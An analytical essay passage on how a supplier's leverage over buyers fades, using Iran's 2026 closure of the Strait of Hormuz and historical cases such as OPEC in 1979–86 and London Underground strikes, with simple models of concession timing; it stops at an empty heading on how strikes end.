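Unlike Russia, which withheld its own gas, Iran mostly withheld its neighbours' oil in 2026. It did this by making the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Gulf by sea, too dangerous for tankers. The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February, and tanker traffic through the strait nearly stopped within days. Before the war about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it, around a fifth of what the world uses. From March to May the average fell to 2.7 million barrels a day.

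The closure therefore blocked a route and was only partly a seller's refusal to sell. A seller who withholds supply gives up its own revenue, but Iran at first gave up little. Its crude production hardly changed between February and March, while Iraq's fell by two thirds and Saudi Arabia's by 30 per cent because they had nowhere to put the oil. Other countries cannot make a seller sell, but they could clear mines, escort tankers or send the oil another way. Iran had to keep threatening ships to keep the strait closed.

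The closure began as part of the fighting, with no conditions set for ending it. By June, Iran was offering to reopen the strait as its part of a deal.

### From February to December

Most of the figures on the closure come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries and coordinates their emergency oil stocks. The values below are from its monthly reports, starting with the *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March. The price is for North Sea Dated, meaning actual cargoes of North Sea crude with a loading date.

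| 2026 | Gulf oil exports by all routes (million barrels a day) | North Sea Dated (dollars a barrel) | World demand compared with a year earlier (million barrels a day) | World stocks compared with the start of the war (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 24 | About 70 | +0.9 (forecast for 2026) | – |
| Early April | 11 | 144, a record | −5.0 (average for April to June) | About −130 |
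| May | 9.6 | 110 in mid-month | −5.3 | About −350 at the end |
| June | 16.1 | 82 in mid-month, 68 by early July | −5.0 (average for April to June) | About −340 at the end |
| July | 15 | 97 at the end | −3.8 (average for July to September) | −410 at the end |
| September | Rising | 94 at the start | −3.8 (average for July to September) | −509 at the end |
| October | 18.4 | 136 early in the month | −2.7 (forecast for October to December) | −462 at the end |
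| November | Slightly lower than in October | 93 in mid-month | −2.7 (forecast for October to December) | Not yet known |

The stock figures up to June are sums of monthly changes, some of which the IEA later revised. The autumn figures come from news summaries of IEA reports, mainly Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* and Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus*.

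Compared with its prewar price, a cargo of crude cost $74 a barrel more in early April, slightly less in early July, $66 more in early October and $23 more in mid-November. An adjustment half-life fitted to these numbers would be meaningless, because buyers adapting caused only some of the movement. Much of it came from the strait opening and closing, or from traders changing their minds about whether it would open or close.

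### How the world covered the loss in May

Gulf exports were lowest in May, when producers sent about 17 million barrels a day less through the strait than before the war and about 3 million more by other routes, a net drop of about 14 million. Countries outside the Gulf pumped a little over 1 million barrels a day more than in February. World production was 94.5 million barrels a day, 13.6 million less than before the war, according to the IEA's June report.

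Buyers had to cut their use by less than the missing 13.6 million barrels a day, because in February the world had been producing far more than it needed. Supply that month was 108.1 million barrels a day, while demand in May 2025 had been only 103.2 million, so 4.9 million of the missing barrels were surplus. Demand then fell by 5.3 million, to 97.9 million, which left 3.4 million for stocks to cover. But stocks fell by 4.6 million a day that month, 1.2 million more than these figures imply, so at least one of the estimates is off.

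The surplus was the least painful part of the supply to lose, because it had been going into storage. Stocks rose by 477 million barrels in 2025, according to the IEA's February report, and much of that was oil from countries under sanctions, held at sea. When the strait closed, buyers could cover more than a third of the loss just by no longer adding to their stocks.

China made the largest cut in crude imports. IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), by David Martin and Rebecca Schulz, reports that China's imports fell by 4.6 million barrels a day, or 40 per cent, between February and May. This left more oil for everyone else, just as other EU countries' gas savings had left more gas for Germany. But the cut isn't an additional source in the sum, which already counts China's reduced storage as surplus, its reduced refining as lower demand, and the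 oil it took out of its tanks from June as stocks.

The emergency release also helped less than its size suggests. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to make 400 million barrels available from their reserves, more than ever before. That would cover only 29 days of losses at May's rate, and governments couldn't deliver it nearly that fast. At the end of May their stocks were 163 million barrels lower than before the war, and they released about 44 million more in June, so about half of the promised oil had arrived after nearly four months. In mid-November, 71 million barrels were still due to be released by the end of February 2027, according to Lawler's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*.

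### What could last and what would run out

| Response | Size in May (million barrels a day) | How long it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| No longer adding to stocks | About 5 | As long as the closure |
| Using up stocks, including emergency reserves | 3.4 to 4.6 | Until usable stocks run low |
| Pipelines and ports that avoid the strait | About 3 more than before | Indefinitely, unless someone attacks them |
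| Higher output outside the Gulf | A little over 1 | Indefinitely, and it grows slowly |
| Lower demand | 5.3 | Partly lasting, but much of it was people going without |

The bypass routes worked quickly because the Gulf states had built them years before. A pipeline begun in March would not have been carrying oil by December. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline across the country to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, where it raised exports from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million by early June. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could send 1.8 million barrels a day to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and Iraq had a pipeline to Turkey. In early April, when the IEA counted 3.8 million barrels a day still going through the strait, these routes together already carried 7.2 million, up from less than 4 million.

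From April the UAE also sent its tankers through the strait itself, close to the coast of Oman and with their tracking signals off. Its total exports rose from 1.9 million barrels a day in March to 4.3 million in early June, almost 85 per cent of the pre-war level.

Other exporters helped less than shipping figures suggest. By May, countries around the Atlantic were exporting 3.5 million more barrels of crude a day than in February, mostly to Asia. Since output outside the Gulf had risen by only a little over 1 million barrels a day, most of the extra exports must have come out of storage or from refineries that would otherwise have used them. Record American exports, for instance, drew on industry and government stocks as well as higher production. The small rise in output fits Kilian and Patel's finding that American shale producers barely responded in the first months.

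Jet fuel was one of the better cases of substitution. Europe had bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East, and the price nearly tripled when those supplies stopped. Refiners in Europe and the United States then adjusted their refineries to get more jet fuel out of each barrel of crude, and Nigeria's large Dangote refinery increased its exports. By July, fears of a shortage had eased. But the diesel market tightened, possibly as a result, since the two fuels come from neighbouring fractions of crude oil and a refinery that makes more of one often makes less of the other.

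Lower demand is the hardest item to classify. Plastics makers in Asia cut production because they couldn't get raw materials, airlines cancelled flights, and households that cook with bottled gas had trouble finding any. These reductions balanced the market, but they were harm caused by the closure rather than a way around it. The IEA expects some of the reduction to last. According to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), high prices are speeding up the switch to electric and more efficient cars, so demand for road fuel will recover only slightly in 2027. Even so, total demand in 2027 is forecast to be just 0.7 million barrels a day below 2025, a small change compared with the 20 million that used to pass through the strait.

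### Why prices rose again

The first fall in oil prices ended when the ceasefire broke down. Iran and the United States had agreed in June to stop fighting and reopen the strait, but fighting resumed on 7 and 8 July. The strait was effectively closed again, and crude rose from $68 a barrel early in the month to as much as $105 on 23 July.

The autumn price rise is harder to explain. North Sea Dated climbed from about $94 at the start of September to $136 in early October, close to its April record, even though world supply grew by 3 million barrels a day in September. If the price had depended only on world oil production, it should have fallen.

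Much of the oil was still at sea. Infostart's *2027-ig is elhúzódhat a probléma, amely az üzemanyagárakat is felhajthatja* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the IEA's October report, says that stocks on land fell by 113 million barrels in September, but total stocks fell by only 10 million because oil on ships rose by 103 million. A refinery with low tanks can't use a cargo that is three weeks away, so it bids for one nearby. This probably explains why North Sea cargo prices rose by 43 per cent between the start of September and mid-October, while Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, rose by 13 per cent (dpa-AFX, *Escalation Of Attacks Threatens To Derail Recovery In Middle East Oil Exports*).

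Attacks made the delays worse. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, stepped up their attacks in October, and other attacks hit tankers and energy installations around the region. Tanker rates reached a record. The danger extended to the routes that bypass Hormuz. Oil shipped from Yanbu in Saudi Arabia avoids Hormuz, but the shortest route from there to Asia passes through Bab el-Mandeb, a narrow strait beside Yemen. In August the IEA had listed unhindered passage through Bab el-Mandeb among the things that no agreement had yet secured.

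Diesel was scarce partly because Gulf exports of refined fuels were still less than half their pre-war level, as damaged and idle refineries took longer to restart than oil wells. Ukrainian drones were also hitting Russian refineries. Together, the Middle East and Russia exported 1.3 million fewer barrels of diesel a day in September than a year earlier, and extra supplies from other countries replaced less than half of that. Diesel cost around $220 a barrel in Europe. Emergency reserves were mostly crude, so they could do little to relieve a shortage caused by a lack of working refineries.

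The pressure eased as tankers reached their destinations. North Sea Dated was back at about $93 a barrel by mid-November. Gulf exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day in October, but this was still 26 per cent below the pre-war level. European diesel still cost 77 per cent more than before the war.

### Was Iran's leverage fading?

By November there was a good case that Iran's leverage was fading. Iran kept attacking ships, but oil still left the Gulf. Voice of America's *Ціни на нафту стабільні, попри нові атаки на танкери в Ормузькій протоці* cites a United Nations agency's count of 15 confirmed incidents involving ships in and around the Gulf in the first 20 days of the month. Crude prices fell during those weeks, and late in the month Brent cost between $87 and $95 a barrel, depending on the report. The IEA now expected supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day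 in the last quarter of the year.

The opposing view is that the world had coped so far by using up its reserves. At the end of October, total stocks were still 462 million barrels lower than before the war, and stocks on land were at their lowest since at least 2016. By early December, the United States' strategic reserve was smaller than at any time since records began in 1982, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes*. The best evidence for this view is from the autumn, when each missing barrel seemed to raise prices more because stocks were low. In May, when Gulf exports were at their lowest, oil cargoes cost about $110 a barrel. By early October, exports had recovered a long way, but cargoes cost $136 a barrel.

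The reserves were far from empty. Before the war, governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 1.25 billion barrels for emergencies and required companies to hold another 600 million. By the formula for how long stocks last, that would cover withdrawals at May's rate for more than a year. But governments won't use all of it, since they want to keep some for a worse emergency, and the stocks contain too little diesel.

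A rough calculation helps to weigh the two views. If Iran had again pushed Gulf exports down to their May level in late autumn, they would have fallen from 18.4 to 9.6 million barrels a day, a loss of 8.8 million. After using up the surplus of 1.7 million, buyers would have had to find about 7 million barrels a day from stocks or by using less, compared with 8.7 million in May. But in May they started with full tanks and normal consumption, while in the autumn they were already using 2.7 million barrels a day less than a year before.

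So a complete closure might have hurt nearly as much in November as in the spring, or more. Buyers still depended on Gulf oil. Iran had lost leverage mainly because it could no longer stop as much of that oil. Tankers switched off their signals and stayed close to the Omani coast, American forces helped ships through, and Saudi Arabia used its pipeline. These measures work against a blocked route, but they would not help if a producer kept its oil in the ground.

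Ship counts can understate the recovery in Gulf exports, because they are likely to miss tankers that have switched off their signals and they leave out oil that goes by pipeline. *Oil crisis deepens* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported in mid-September that traffic had collapsed to four vessels a day, although Gulf exports were recovering strongly that month.

The stocks could also recover. The IEA forecasts a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, which would replace the lost 462 million barrels in about four months. That forecast deserves some scepticism, because in October the agency still expected a shortage through the end of the year, and a month later it expected a surplus. It also repeatedly lowered its estimate of demand, as people went without oil for longer than it had expected. Before the war it thought the world would use 0.85 million barrels a day more in 2026 than in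 2025. By June it expected 1.1 million less, by August 1.6 million less and by November 2.7 million less.

The physical shortages were also worst in Asia rather than in the United States, the country Iran wanted concessions from. The United States exports large amounts of oil, so high prices enriched American producers while they hurt American drivers. Like the Lancashire mill workers, Asian buyers could press the government whose decision mattered but couldn't make the decision themselves. Americans did feel the diesel shortage. The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026) reports that US diesel prices reached records in the autumn.

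### What Iran gained and what it paid

In mid-April the United States responded to the closure with a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Iran's crude production fell by more than a third, from 3.7 million barrels a day in February to 2.3 million in May.

Under the interim agreement of June, Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would stop blocking Iranian oil exports. The National's *IEA warns of slow Gulf oil recovery even as Hormuz deal nears* (2026) reported that the two sides would go on negotiating about Iran's nuclear programme for another 60 days. Iran gained little from these terms compared with its position in February. It regained trade that it had lost only in April, and got a pause in a war that had begun with attacks on it.

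It is hard to say how much the oil shortage contributed to the American decision. Prices had been falling for weeks by then, partly because traders expected a deal. But oil stocks were shrinking faster in May than in any earlier month of the war, and the head of the IEA had warned that markets could enter a "red zone" in July and August. Washington may have acted on the prospect of a shortage, as Europe and Japan had in November 1973. Iran also had reason to settle because the blockade was costing it most of its export income.

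Conceding also brought the oil back quickly, which made Iran's offer more valuable. The IEA had cautioned that flows might need two months or more to resume, but Gulf exports rose by 6.5 million barrels a day in June because loaded tankers had been waiting inside the Gulf and producers had full storage to empty. According to the IEA's July report, this increase brought crude below its pre-war price.

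But the agreement lasted about three weeks before the fighting resumed. In August, President Trump said he had called off planned strikes at the request of Iran and other countries, and that the two sides had agreed on a deal for the strait (Al-Monitor, *Oil falls 5% after Trump calls off Iran strikes*, 2026). No lasting reopening followed. *Oil prices Strait of Hormuz talks stall over Iranian demands* (Mishra, 2026) reported that continued Iranian demands were complicating the talks, and in September Iran rejected talks altogether.

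By late November Iran was asking for more than the June agreement had given it. La Gaceta's *Irán endurece Ormuz, pero el petróleo sigue en baja* reports that Iran's army commander ordered the navy to tighten the closure every day until the United States accepted seven conditions. These included an end to the conflict on all fronts, including Lebanon, and the release of Iranian assets frozen abroad. The speaker of Iran's parliament, who had led its delegation in the earlier talks, ruled out any negotiation until the United States met the conditions. The United States had not accepted them, although Pakistan and Qatar were trying to mediate.

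The blockade had meanwhile become more damaging to Iran. Pavel Molchanov, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, estimated in early December that it had stopped nearly all of Iran's exports, about 2 million barrels a day. At $90 a barrel those exports would bring in $180 million a day, though Iran has usually had to sell at a discount. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that Iran hadn't been able to load a single tanker since August. He had an interest in saying so, but Molchanov's estimate is consistent with his claim. When Iran first blocked other countries' oil, it lost little itself. Nine months later its neighbours were exporting about three quarters of what they had before the war, and Iran was exporting almost nothing.

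Neither side had given way by early December. Clashes in the strait were the most intense since the summer, and Trump had said that strikes on Iran might resume after the New Year. Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reported on 2 December that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had announced that mines had struck several more tankers, and that the chief of staff was threatening to attack oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked Iran's. Brent rose 0.7 per cent that day, to about $95.

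## Can a supplier keep its leverage from fading?

Leverage fades when buyers have a substitute and a good reason to switch to it. A supplier that can remove either may keep its leverage for years, but doing so usually reduces its income or limits how hard it can press buyers.

### When nothing can replace the input

A supplier keeps its leverage as long as buyers can't replace the input within the time that matters to the target, as with China and ASML's chip machines. The supplier only has to keep refusing to sell and accept the lost sales. But most inputs have a substitute at some price, and that price limits what the supplier can get from the target.

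In the 1970s, clay limited how much exporters could charge for bauxite, the ore that aluminium makers normally use. In *Gains to Producers from the Cartelization of Exhaustible Resources*, Pindyck (1976) calculated that aluminium makers could switch to clay, which is abundant, once bauxite cost about $15.60 a tonne. Below that price they would hardly cut back, because at $8 a tonne bauxite made up only 8 per cent of the cost of aluminium. He put the elasticity of demand at 0.016 in the short run and 0.08 in the long run. The exporting countries had formed the International Bauxite Association and were selling at $12 to $14, about twice the price he expected under competition. By his calculations, they could keep that up for 20 or 30 years. Stopping sales altogether would have given aluminium makers a reason to build plants that used clay.

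### Cutting supply a little at a time

A buyer invests in a fallback only if it expects to save more than the fallback costs. Suppose a cannery loses €10,000 each day it has no electricity, and a generator costs €50,000 a year. The generator is worth having only if the cannery expects more than five days without power each year. Power workers who strike for four days a year can therefore cost the cannery €40,000 every year without giving it a reason to get a generator.

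In general, a buyer that loses *L* a day and can protect itself for *F* a year will tolerate up to *F*/*L* days of interruption a year. The supplier can preserve its leverage this way only if the yearly loss stays below *F*. The losses may still add up, since ten years of such strikes would cost the cannery €400,000, but they won't force a quick concession from a buyer that looks only a few months ahead.

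Strikes on the London Underground have followed a similar pattern. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) lists five days in October and November 2010 on which strikes closed between 94 and 134 stations. Few commuters would buy a car because of five days of closures. Unions also keep strikes short because their members lose pay, so the pattern doesn't prove that the unions were trying to stop commuters from adapting.

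### Threatening without stopping supply

A supplier that only threatens a cutoff keeps its income, and its buyers learn little about managing without it. China recently took this approach with its restrictions on rare-earth exports, relying more on threats and licensing than on a full cutoff. Buyers may prepare anyway, as Russia did against financial sanctions after 2014, but a small risk gives them little reason to. If the cannery sees a one in ten chance of losing power for 40 days next year, it expects four days without power on average and still doesn't buy the generator.

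However, buyers may stop believing a threat that the supplier never carries out. Saudi Arabia had this problem with its partners in OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. In the early 1980s it was cutting its own output to support the oil price while other members exceeded their quotas, and it warned them what would happen if it stopped. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that years of such efforts achieved nothing, and Saudi Arabia finally let the price fall. Gately thought this would make its future threats more credible.

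### Undercutting or blocking the alternatives

A supplier with low costs can also sell so cheaply that alternatives aren't worth building. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, briefly falling below $10 a barrel, oil companies with higher costs than OPEC delayed new projects, according to AOG Digital's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes*. The collapse also cost OPEC's members much of their income. The Saudi royal family wanted higher prices, and that year it dismissed Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the oil minister who had championed the policy.

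A supplier can also block alternatives by force, as in the 2026 attacks on the Gulf's bypass routes, but this can bring new opponents into the dispute.

Undercutting rivals conflicts with withholding supply, because withholding pushes up the price, and rivals need a higher price to grow. Economists have studied how a supplier that cares only about profit should balance the two.

### High prices first, lower prices later

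Gaskins (1971), in *Dynamic limit pricing*, considered a dominant supplier whose rivals enter the market slowly. The limit price is the highest price that attracts no new rivals. Whenever the supplier charges more, the rivals' output grows at a rate proportional to the difference:

growth in rivals' output = *k*(*p* − *p*₀)

where *p* is the supplier's price, *p*₀ is the limit price and *k* measures how quickly rivals respond. The supplier chooses the path of prices that gives it the largest total profit, counting future profits for less than present ones.

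Suppose customers buy 100 units a year at the limit price of €50, and one unit fewer for each euro above it. The supplier starts with no rivals and discounts future profits by 10 per cent a year. The table shows its best plan under different conditions.

| Supplier's cost per unit | Growth in rivals' yearly output for each euro above €50 | Starting price | Time for the price to fall halfway to €50 | Rivals' eventual sales, out of 100 units |
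|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 0.5 units | €59 | 6 years | 40 |
| €40 | 0.1 units | €79 | 19 years | 80 |
| €50 | 0.5 units | €73 | 6 years | 100 |

A high price is most profitable at the start, when the supplier still has most of its customers. As rivals grow, the supplier sells fewer units and gains less from charging extra, so it lowers its price towards the limit price. If rivals respond more slowly, it charges more and eventually loses more of the market. A supplier without a cost advantage eventually loses all its customers.

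So a supplier may knowingly let its power fade because the early profits are worth more to it than the customers it will lose. A supplier that wanted a political concession could likewise press as hard as possible in the first months, even though this would shorten the time its leverage lasted.

In Gaskins's model, rivals respond to today's price without considering what the supplier will charge next year. Berck, in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, objects that a low-cost supplier with unlimited capacity could drive its rivals out entirely if it could commit to its future prices. That commitment would be hard to make credible, because investors would know that the supplier would be tempted to raise its price again once the rivals had gone.

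### What three cartels could gain

Pindyck applied similar reasoning to cartels that sell oil, bauxite and copper, all of which will eventually run out. In these models, buyers and rival producers both adjust slowly. For oil at $12 a barrel, the elasticity of demand rises from 0.09 in the first year to 0.90 in the long run, and the elasticity of rival supply rises from 0.16 to 0.52. He compared a cartel that acts as one seller with the same producers competing against each other.

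| | Oil | Bauxite | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel's share of non-communist production | About two thirds | About two thirds | About one third |
| Best cartel price in 1975 | $13.24 a barrel | $13.03 a tonne | $1.23 a pound |
| Lowest price in the next five years | $9.82 | $12.34 | $0.73 |
| Competitive price in 1975 | $4.62 | $6.43 | $0.79 |
| Extra profit from the cartel over at least 40 years, discounted at 5% a year | 54% | 63% | 8% |
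| The same, discounted at 10% a year | 94% | 395% | 31% |

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the oil cartel does best to charge a high price while buyers cannot easily switch, cut it by about a quarter over four years, and then raise it slowly as reserves shrink. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the cartel's profits over the first five years are almost six times those of competing producers, but over the full period they are less than twice as large. *Dynamic Optimal Pricing to Deter Entry under Constrained Supply* finds that a monopolist with a limited resource may follow the same price pattern when high prices attract competitors.

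Copper is different because much of it comes from scrap. A high price soon brings old pipes and wire onto the market, and the cartel controls too little of the remaining supply to offset this. Pindyck (1978) concluded that market share and slow adjustment explained the differences better than the resources being finite. The exact elasticities mattered less, since doubling those for oil demand lowered the cartel's best price by under 20 per cent.

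### Oil producers from 1979 to 1986

In Pindyck's model, OPEC's best course was to lower its price after the first big increase, in 1973–74. OPEC instead raised the price again when the Iranian revolution disrupted supply in 1979. The average OPEC price rose from about $19 a barrel that year to about $34 in 1981, according to the CIA's *OPEC Handbook Statistical Annex*. Adjusted for inflation, the 1981 price was about twice the price Pindyck had calculated as best for OPEC. The producers wanted money this time, so the higher price was itself their gain from buyers.

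Buyers and rival producers responded on a large scale. World oil demand fell by about 10 per cent between 1979 and 1983, and output outside OPEC rose by 15 per cent between 1980 and 1985, with large increases from Mexico and the North Sea. By 1985 the United States was 32 per cent more oil-efficient than in 1973, according to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*. Some of the fall in demand came from a recession rather than from buyers finding ways to manage with less oil.

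Almost the whole adjustment fell on OPEC, because it was selling whatever others didn't supply. If OPEC starts with 49 of every 100 barrels, and total demand drops to 90 while other producers go from 51 barrels to 59, OPEC is left with 31, a fall of more than a third. Demand for OPEC's oil actually fell by half, from 31 million barrels a day to 15.5 million in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC Hike Paces 1.4% Rise in 1990 World Crude Output* puts OPEC's share of world output at 49.1 per cent in 1979 and 29.9 per cent in 1985.

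Saudi Arabia cut back the most. Time magazine reported that its output fell from 10.3 million barrels a day in 1981 to 2 million in June 1985, less than Britain was pumping. OPEC slowed the fall in prices, but only by selling far less. Its revenue after inflation in 1983–85 was less than half its 1980–81 level.

From August 1985 Saudi Arabia and its neighbours raised their output to win back customers, and within a year the price of oil had fallen to about $12 a barrel. Saudi revenue fell only slightly because the country was selling so much more oil. After inflation, OPEC as a whole earned little more than it had before the first price increase in 1973.

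Experts misjudged the timing in both directions. In March 1974 the economist Milton Friedman claimed that the Arab producers could not keep the price at $10 for long, even if they cut their output to zero. The price stayed above that level for more than a decade. In 1980–81, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum compared ten oil-market models. Gately reports that only one projected a fall in demand for OPEC's oil as large as the one that followed. Three projected lower prices, but each expected less than half of the actual decline by 1985. Even good data on past responses may therefore be a poor guide to when a supplier's leverage will run out.

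### Why buyers often don't come back

Low prices did not quickly undo these changes, partly because rivals had already paid for their new equipment. Suppose an oil field costs $15 a barrel to develop and $5 a barrel to run. A company needs a price above $20 to start the project, but once the field is open, it keeps pumping at any price above $5. At $12, this field stays open, but the company would not develop another like it. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same point about 1986, when prices had to stay low for several years before existing production shrank much. Buyers also keep what they have already installed, such as roof insulation, when heating oil becomes cheaper.

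Buyers may also find that they prefer the alternative. Larcom and colleagues studied this using a strike that disrupted the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 and closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. They had records of journeys made with Oyster cards, the reusable cards that most passengers paid with, from 19 January to 15 February. From these they picked out 18,113 regular commuters who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. (The published study covered nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod, in *Mind the gap*.)

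Larcom and colleagues compared commuters who had to change their journey during the strike with those who did not, to separate the strike's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Among people who had made the same journey every working day before the strike, those who changed during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to end up on a different journey afterwards. *The upside of London Tube strikes*, a summary by the same researchers, puts the effect at about one commuter in 20.

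That estimate may be a little high, because someone about to change jobs could have changed route during the strike for that reason. Larcom and colleagues found a difference of 2.6 points when they instead compared commuters by whether their usual first or last station had closed, which commuters could not control. This figure is probably too low, since it treats people whose connecting station closed as unaffected. The data also end nine days after the strike, so some commuters may have gone back to their old route later.

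The new routes had been available all along. Commuters were more likely to change if they lived where the Underground map distorts distances most. Larcom and colleagues calculate that not experimenting earlier would have been rational only if trying another route for one day had cost a commuter more than £380. As with Germany's loss of Russian gas, people learned what they could manage without only when the supply stopped, and here two days were enough. But most of these commuters switched to another route on the same network, and the study left out anyone who walked or cycled on both strike days, so it doesn't measure how many customers the network lost.

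Carrying out a threat can therefore reduce a supplier's leverage for good, even over buyers who return. If the baker in the earlier example reopens, many households will buy from him again because his bread is better than theirs. But they will still have their bread machines, and the grocer will still have the wholesaler's number. If the town's weekly losses in the next closure start at the level they had reached by the fourth week of the last one, they will start at €400 instead of €1,000. The council could then avoid only €200 in losses by conceding, compared with €2,000 the first time.

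A supplier can regain some leverage if buyers return and let their alternatives decay. A household might sell its bread machine, and oil companies that cancel projects will have less to sell a few years later. In Gately's simulations, a lower price brought buyers back sooner, though it still took years. Demand for OPEC's oil reached 25 million barrels a day in 1990 if the price fell to $10, and in 1997 if it stayed at $26.

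OPEC's share of world output recovered to 38.6 per cent by 1990, regaining a little under half of what it had lost since 1979. *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure*, an economic model from 1976, even implied that an oil cartel would eventually be the only supplier left, because holding back output would make its reserves outlast its rivals'. That had not happened by August 2016. OPEC produced more oil that month than ever before, but its market share was only slightly above 30 per cent, according to Fortune (2016).

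## How quickly do targets concede?

A supplier with fading leverage has more time to win a concession when the target would give up little by conceding and its losses from the withheld supply shrink slowly.

### The concession window

Suppose a target loses *L* in the first week of a cut-off, and the weekly loss halves every *h* weeks as it adapts. If the cut-off never ends, the total loss still ahead on the first day is

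*L* × *h*/ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The loss ahead also halves every *h* weeks, so it eventually falls below *C*, the cost of conceding. That happens after

*T* = *h* × log₂(*L* × *h*/(*C* × ln 2))

weeks. The logarithm counts how many times the loss ahead has to halve before it equals *C*. Until week *T*, conceding costs the target less than holding out, and this period is the concession window. The formula assumes that conceding restores the supply at once and that the target cares as much about future losses as about present ones.

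If a target loses 100 in the first week, its weekly loss halves every eight weeks, and conceding costs 600, then its total expected loss from holding out starts at 1,154. After about 7.5 weeks, the target is still losing 52 a week, but its remaining loss has fallen to 600, so from then on conceding costs more than holding out.

| Adjustment half-life | Loss ahead on the first day | Window if conceding costs 600 | Window if conceding costs 300 |
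|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 577 | None | About 4 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 1,154 | About 7.5 weeks | About 15.5 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 2,308 | About 31 weeks | About 47 weeks |

Asking for half as much lengthens the window by one half-life. Slower adaptation can help the supplier more. If the half-life doubles from 8 to 16 weeks, the window for a concession of 600 roughly quadruples, because the target starts with twice as much to lose and that amount shrinks half as fast.

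The window may never close if adapting leaves a permanent loss, as it could in the bakery town.

### Conceding at once or never

A target that could foresee all this would never hold out for a while and then concede. In the example, conceding costs 600 on the first day and 938 after four weeks, because the target has already lost 338 by then. After 7.5 weeks, it costs 1,154, the same as never conceding. So the target should concede on the first day. If the supplier asked for 1,200, the target should never concede.

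Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995), in *Why do sanctions need time to work?*, came to the same conclusion about economic sanctions, which are government restrictions on trade or finance meant to change another country's behaviour. They argue that if everyone's intentions were certain, sanctions "should either work directly or never at all".

Foresight can leave the supplier with nothing if withholding costs it money and it is free to stop. After 7.5 weeks the target will never pay, so the supplier has no reason to continue. A target that knows this expects to lose only 554 by waiting, less than 600, so it refuses from the start, and a supplier that foresees the refusal never begins withholding.

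If the supplier lowers its demand to 300, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. The target would certainly refuse after week 15.5. From week 7.5, it would lose less than 300 by waiting until week 15.5, so it would refuse then too. Repeating this reasoning shows that it would refuse from the first day. The argument doesn't hold if withholding is profitable, as it was for the oil producers in 1974, or if the target can't be sure that the supplier will stop.

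### Why targets wait

Many targets hold out for weeks or years and then concede. One reason is that neither side knows how long the other can last. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition, after a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s for fights between animals. Each week of the dispute harms both sides, and whichever side gives up first loses the prize.

It makes sense for either side to wait another week if the chance that the other gives up that week, multiplied by what that would be worth, is greater than the cost of waiting. A target that is losing 100 a week and would have to pay 600 if it conceded should wait if it thinks the chance that the supplier gives up that week is more than one in six. Once substitutes have halved its weekly loss, a chance of more than one in twelve is enough. The supplier may also be losing patience during the same weeks,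 for example if strikers are using up their savings. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, cites a model by Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the sanctioning country can bear the costs for longer than the target can resist.

Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk model a target that learns about the other side's resolve while its own economy adapts to sanctions. The longer the sanctions last, the surer the target becomes that they will continue, but the less they hurt. In the main example, the disputed policy is worth at least 1 to the target in each period. Sanctions do permanent damage of 1.5 a period, plus temporary damage that starts at 1.5 and shrinks by a fifth each period. The target initially puts the chance of sanctions in the next period at 50 per cent. It gives in after five periods, when its estimate has risen to 63 per cent.

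The result depends heavily on the permanent damage. If that is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the target gives in only after 63 periods, and if it is 0.9, the target never does. The target also holds out longer if it adapts faster. It complies after one period when the temporary damage shrinks by 5 per cent a period, but after seven when the damage shrinks by 40 per cent. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk conclude that sanctions which have failed for a long time are probably an unnecessary expense, because the target eventually has little left to learn.

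Stockpiles also delay concessions, because a firm with a full warehouse can wait to see whether the supplier gives up. Advance notice delays them too. If a government announces sanctions six months ahead, even a target that plans to comply gains by carrying on until they start.

The target may also doubt that conceding will end the pressure. In the example with a concession of 600, suppose it sees only an even chance that the supplier will resume deliveries. Conceding would then avoid an average loss of 577, which is less than the 600 it would give up, so the target refuses. If it instead expects that paying will invite further demands costing 200, the window shrinks from 7.5 weeks to about four. These doubts delay a concession rather than prevent it only if something later removes them, such as a guarantee, which takes time to negotiate. Iacoviello points out that a target that expects sanctions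 to stay whatever it does has no reason to comply and will invest in adapting to them and evading them.

Politics can have the same effect. The people who decide may not be the ones who suffer, as with British ministers and Lancashire mill workers in 1862. A government that counts only half of the loss will expect to lose 577 instead of 1,154, and will refuse to pay 600. It may change its mind when an election approaches, or a new government may take over. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, cite a study in which targets were more likely to comply if they were democratic or politically volatile. Democracies that imposed sanctions were also more likely to give up on them.

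### How strikes end

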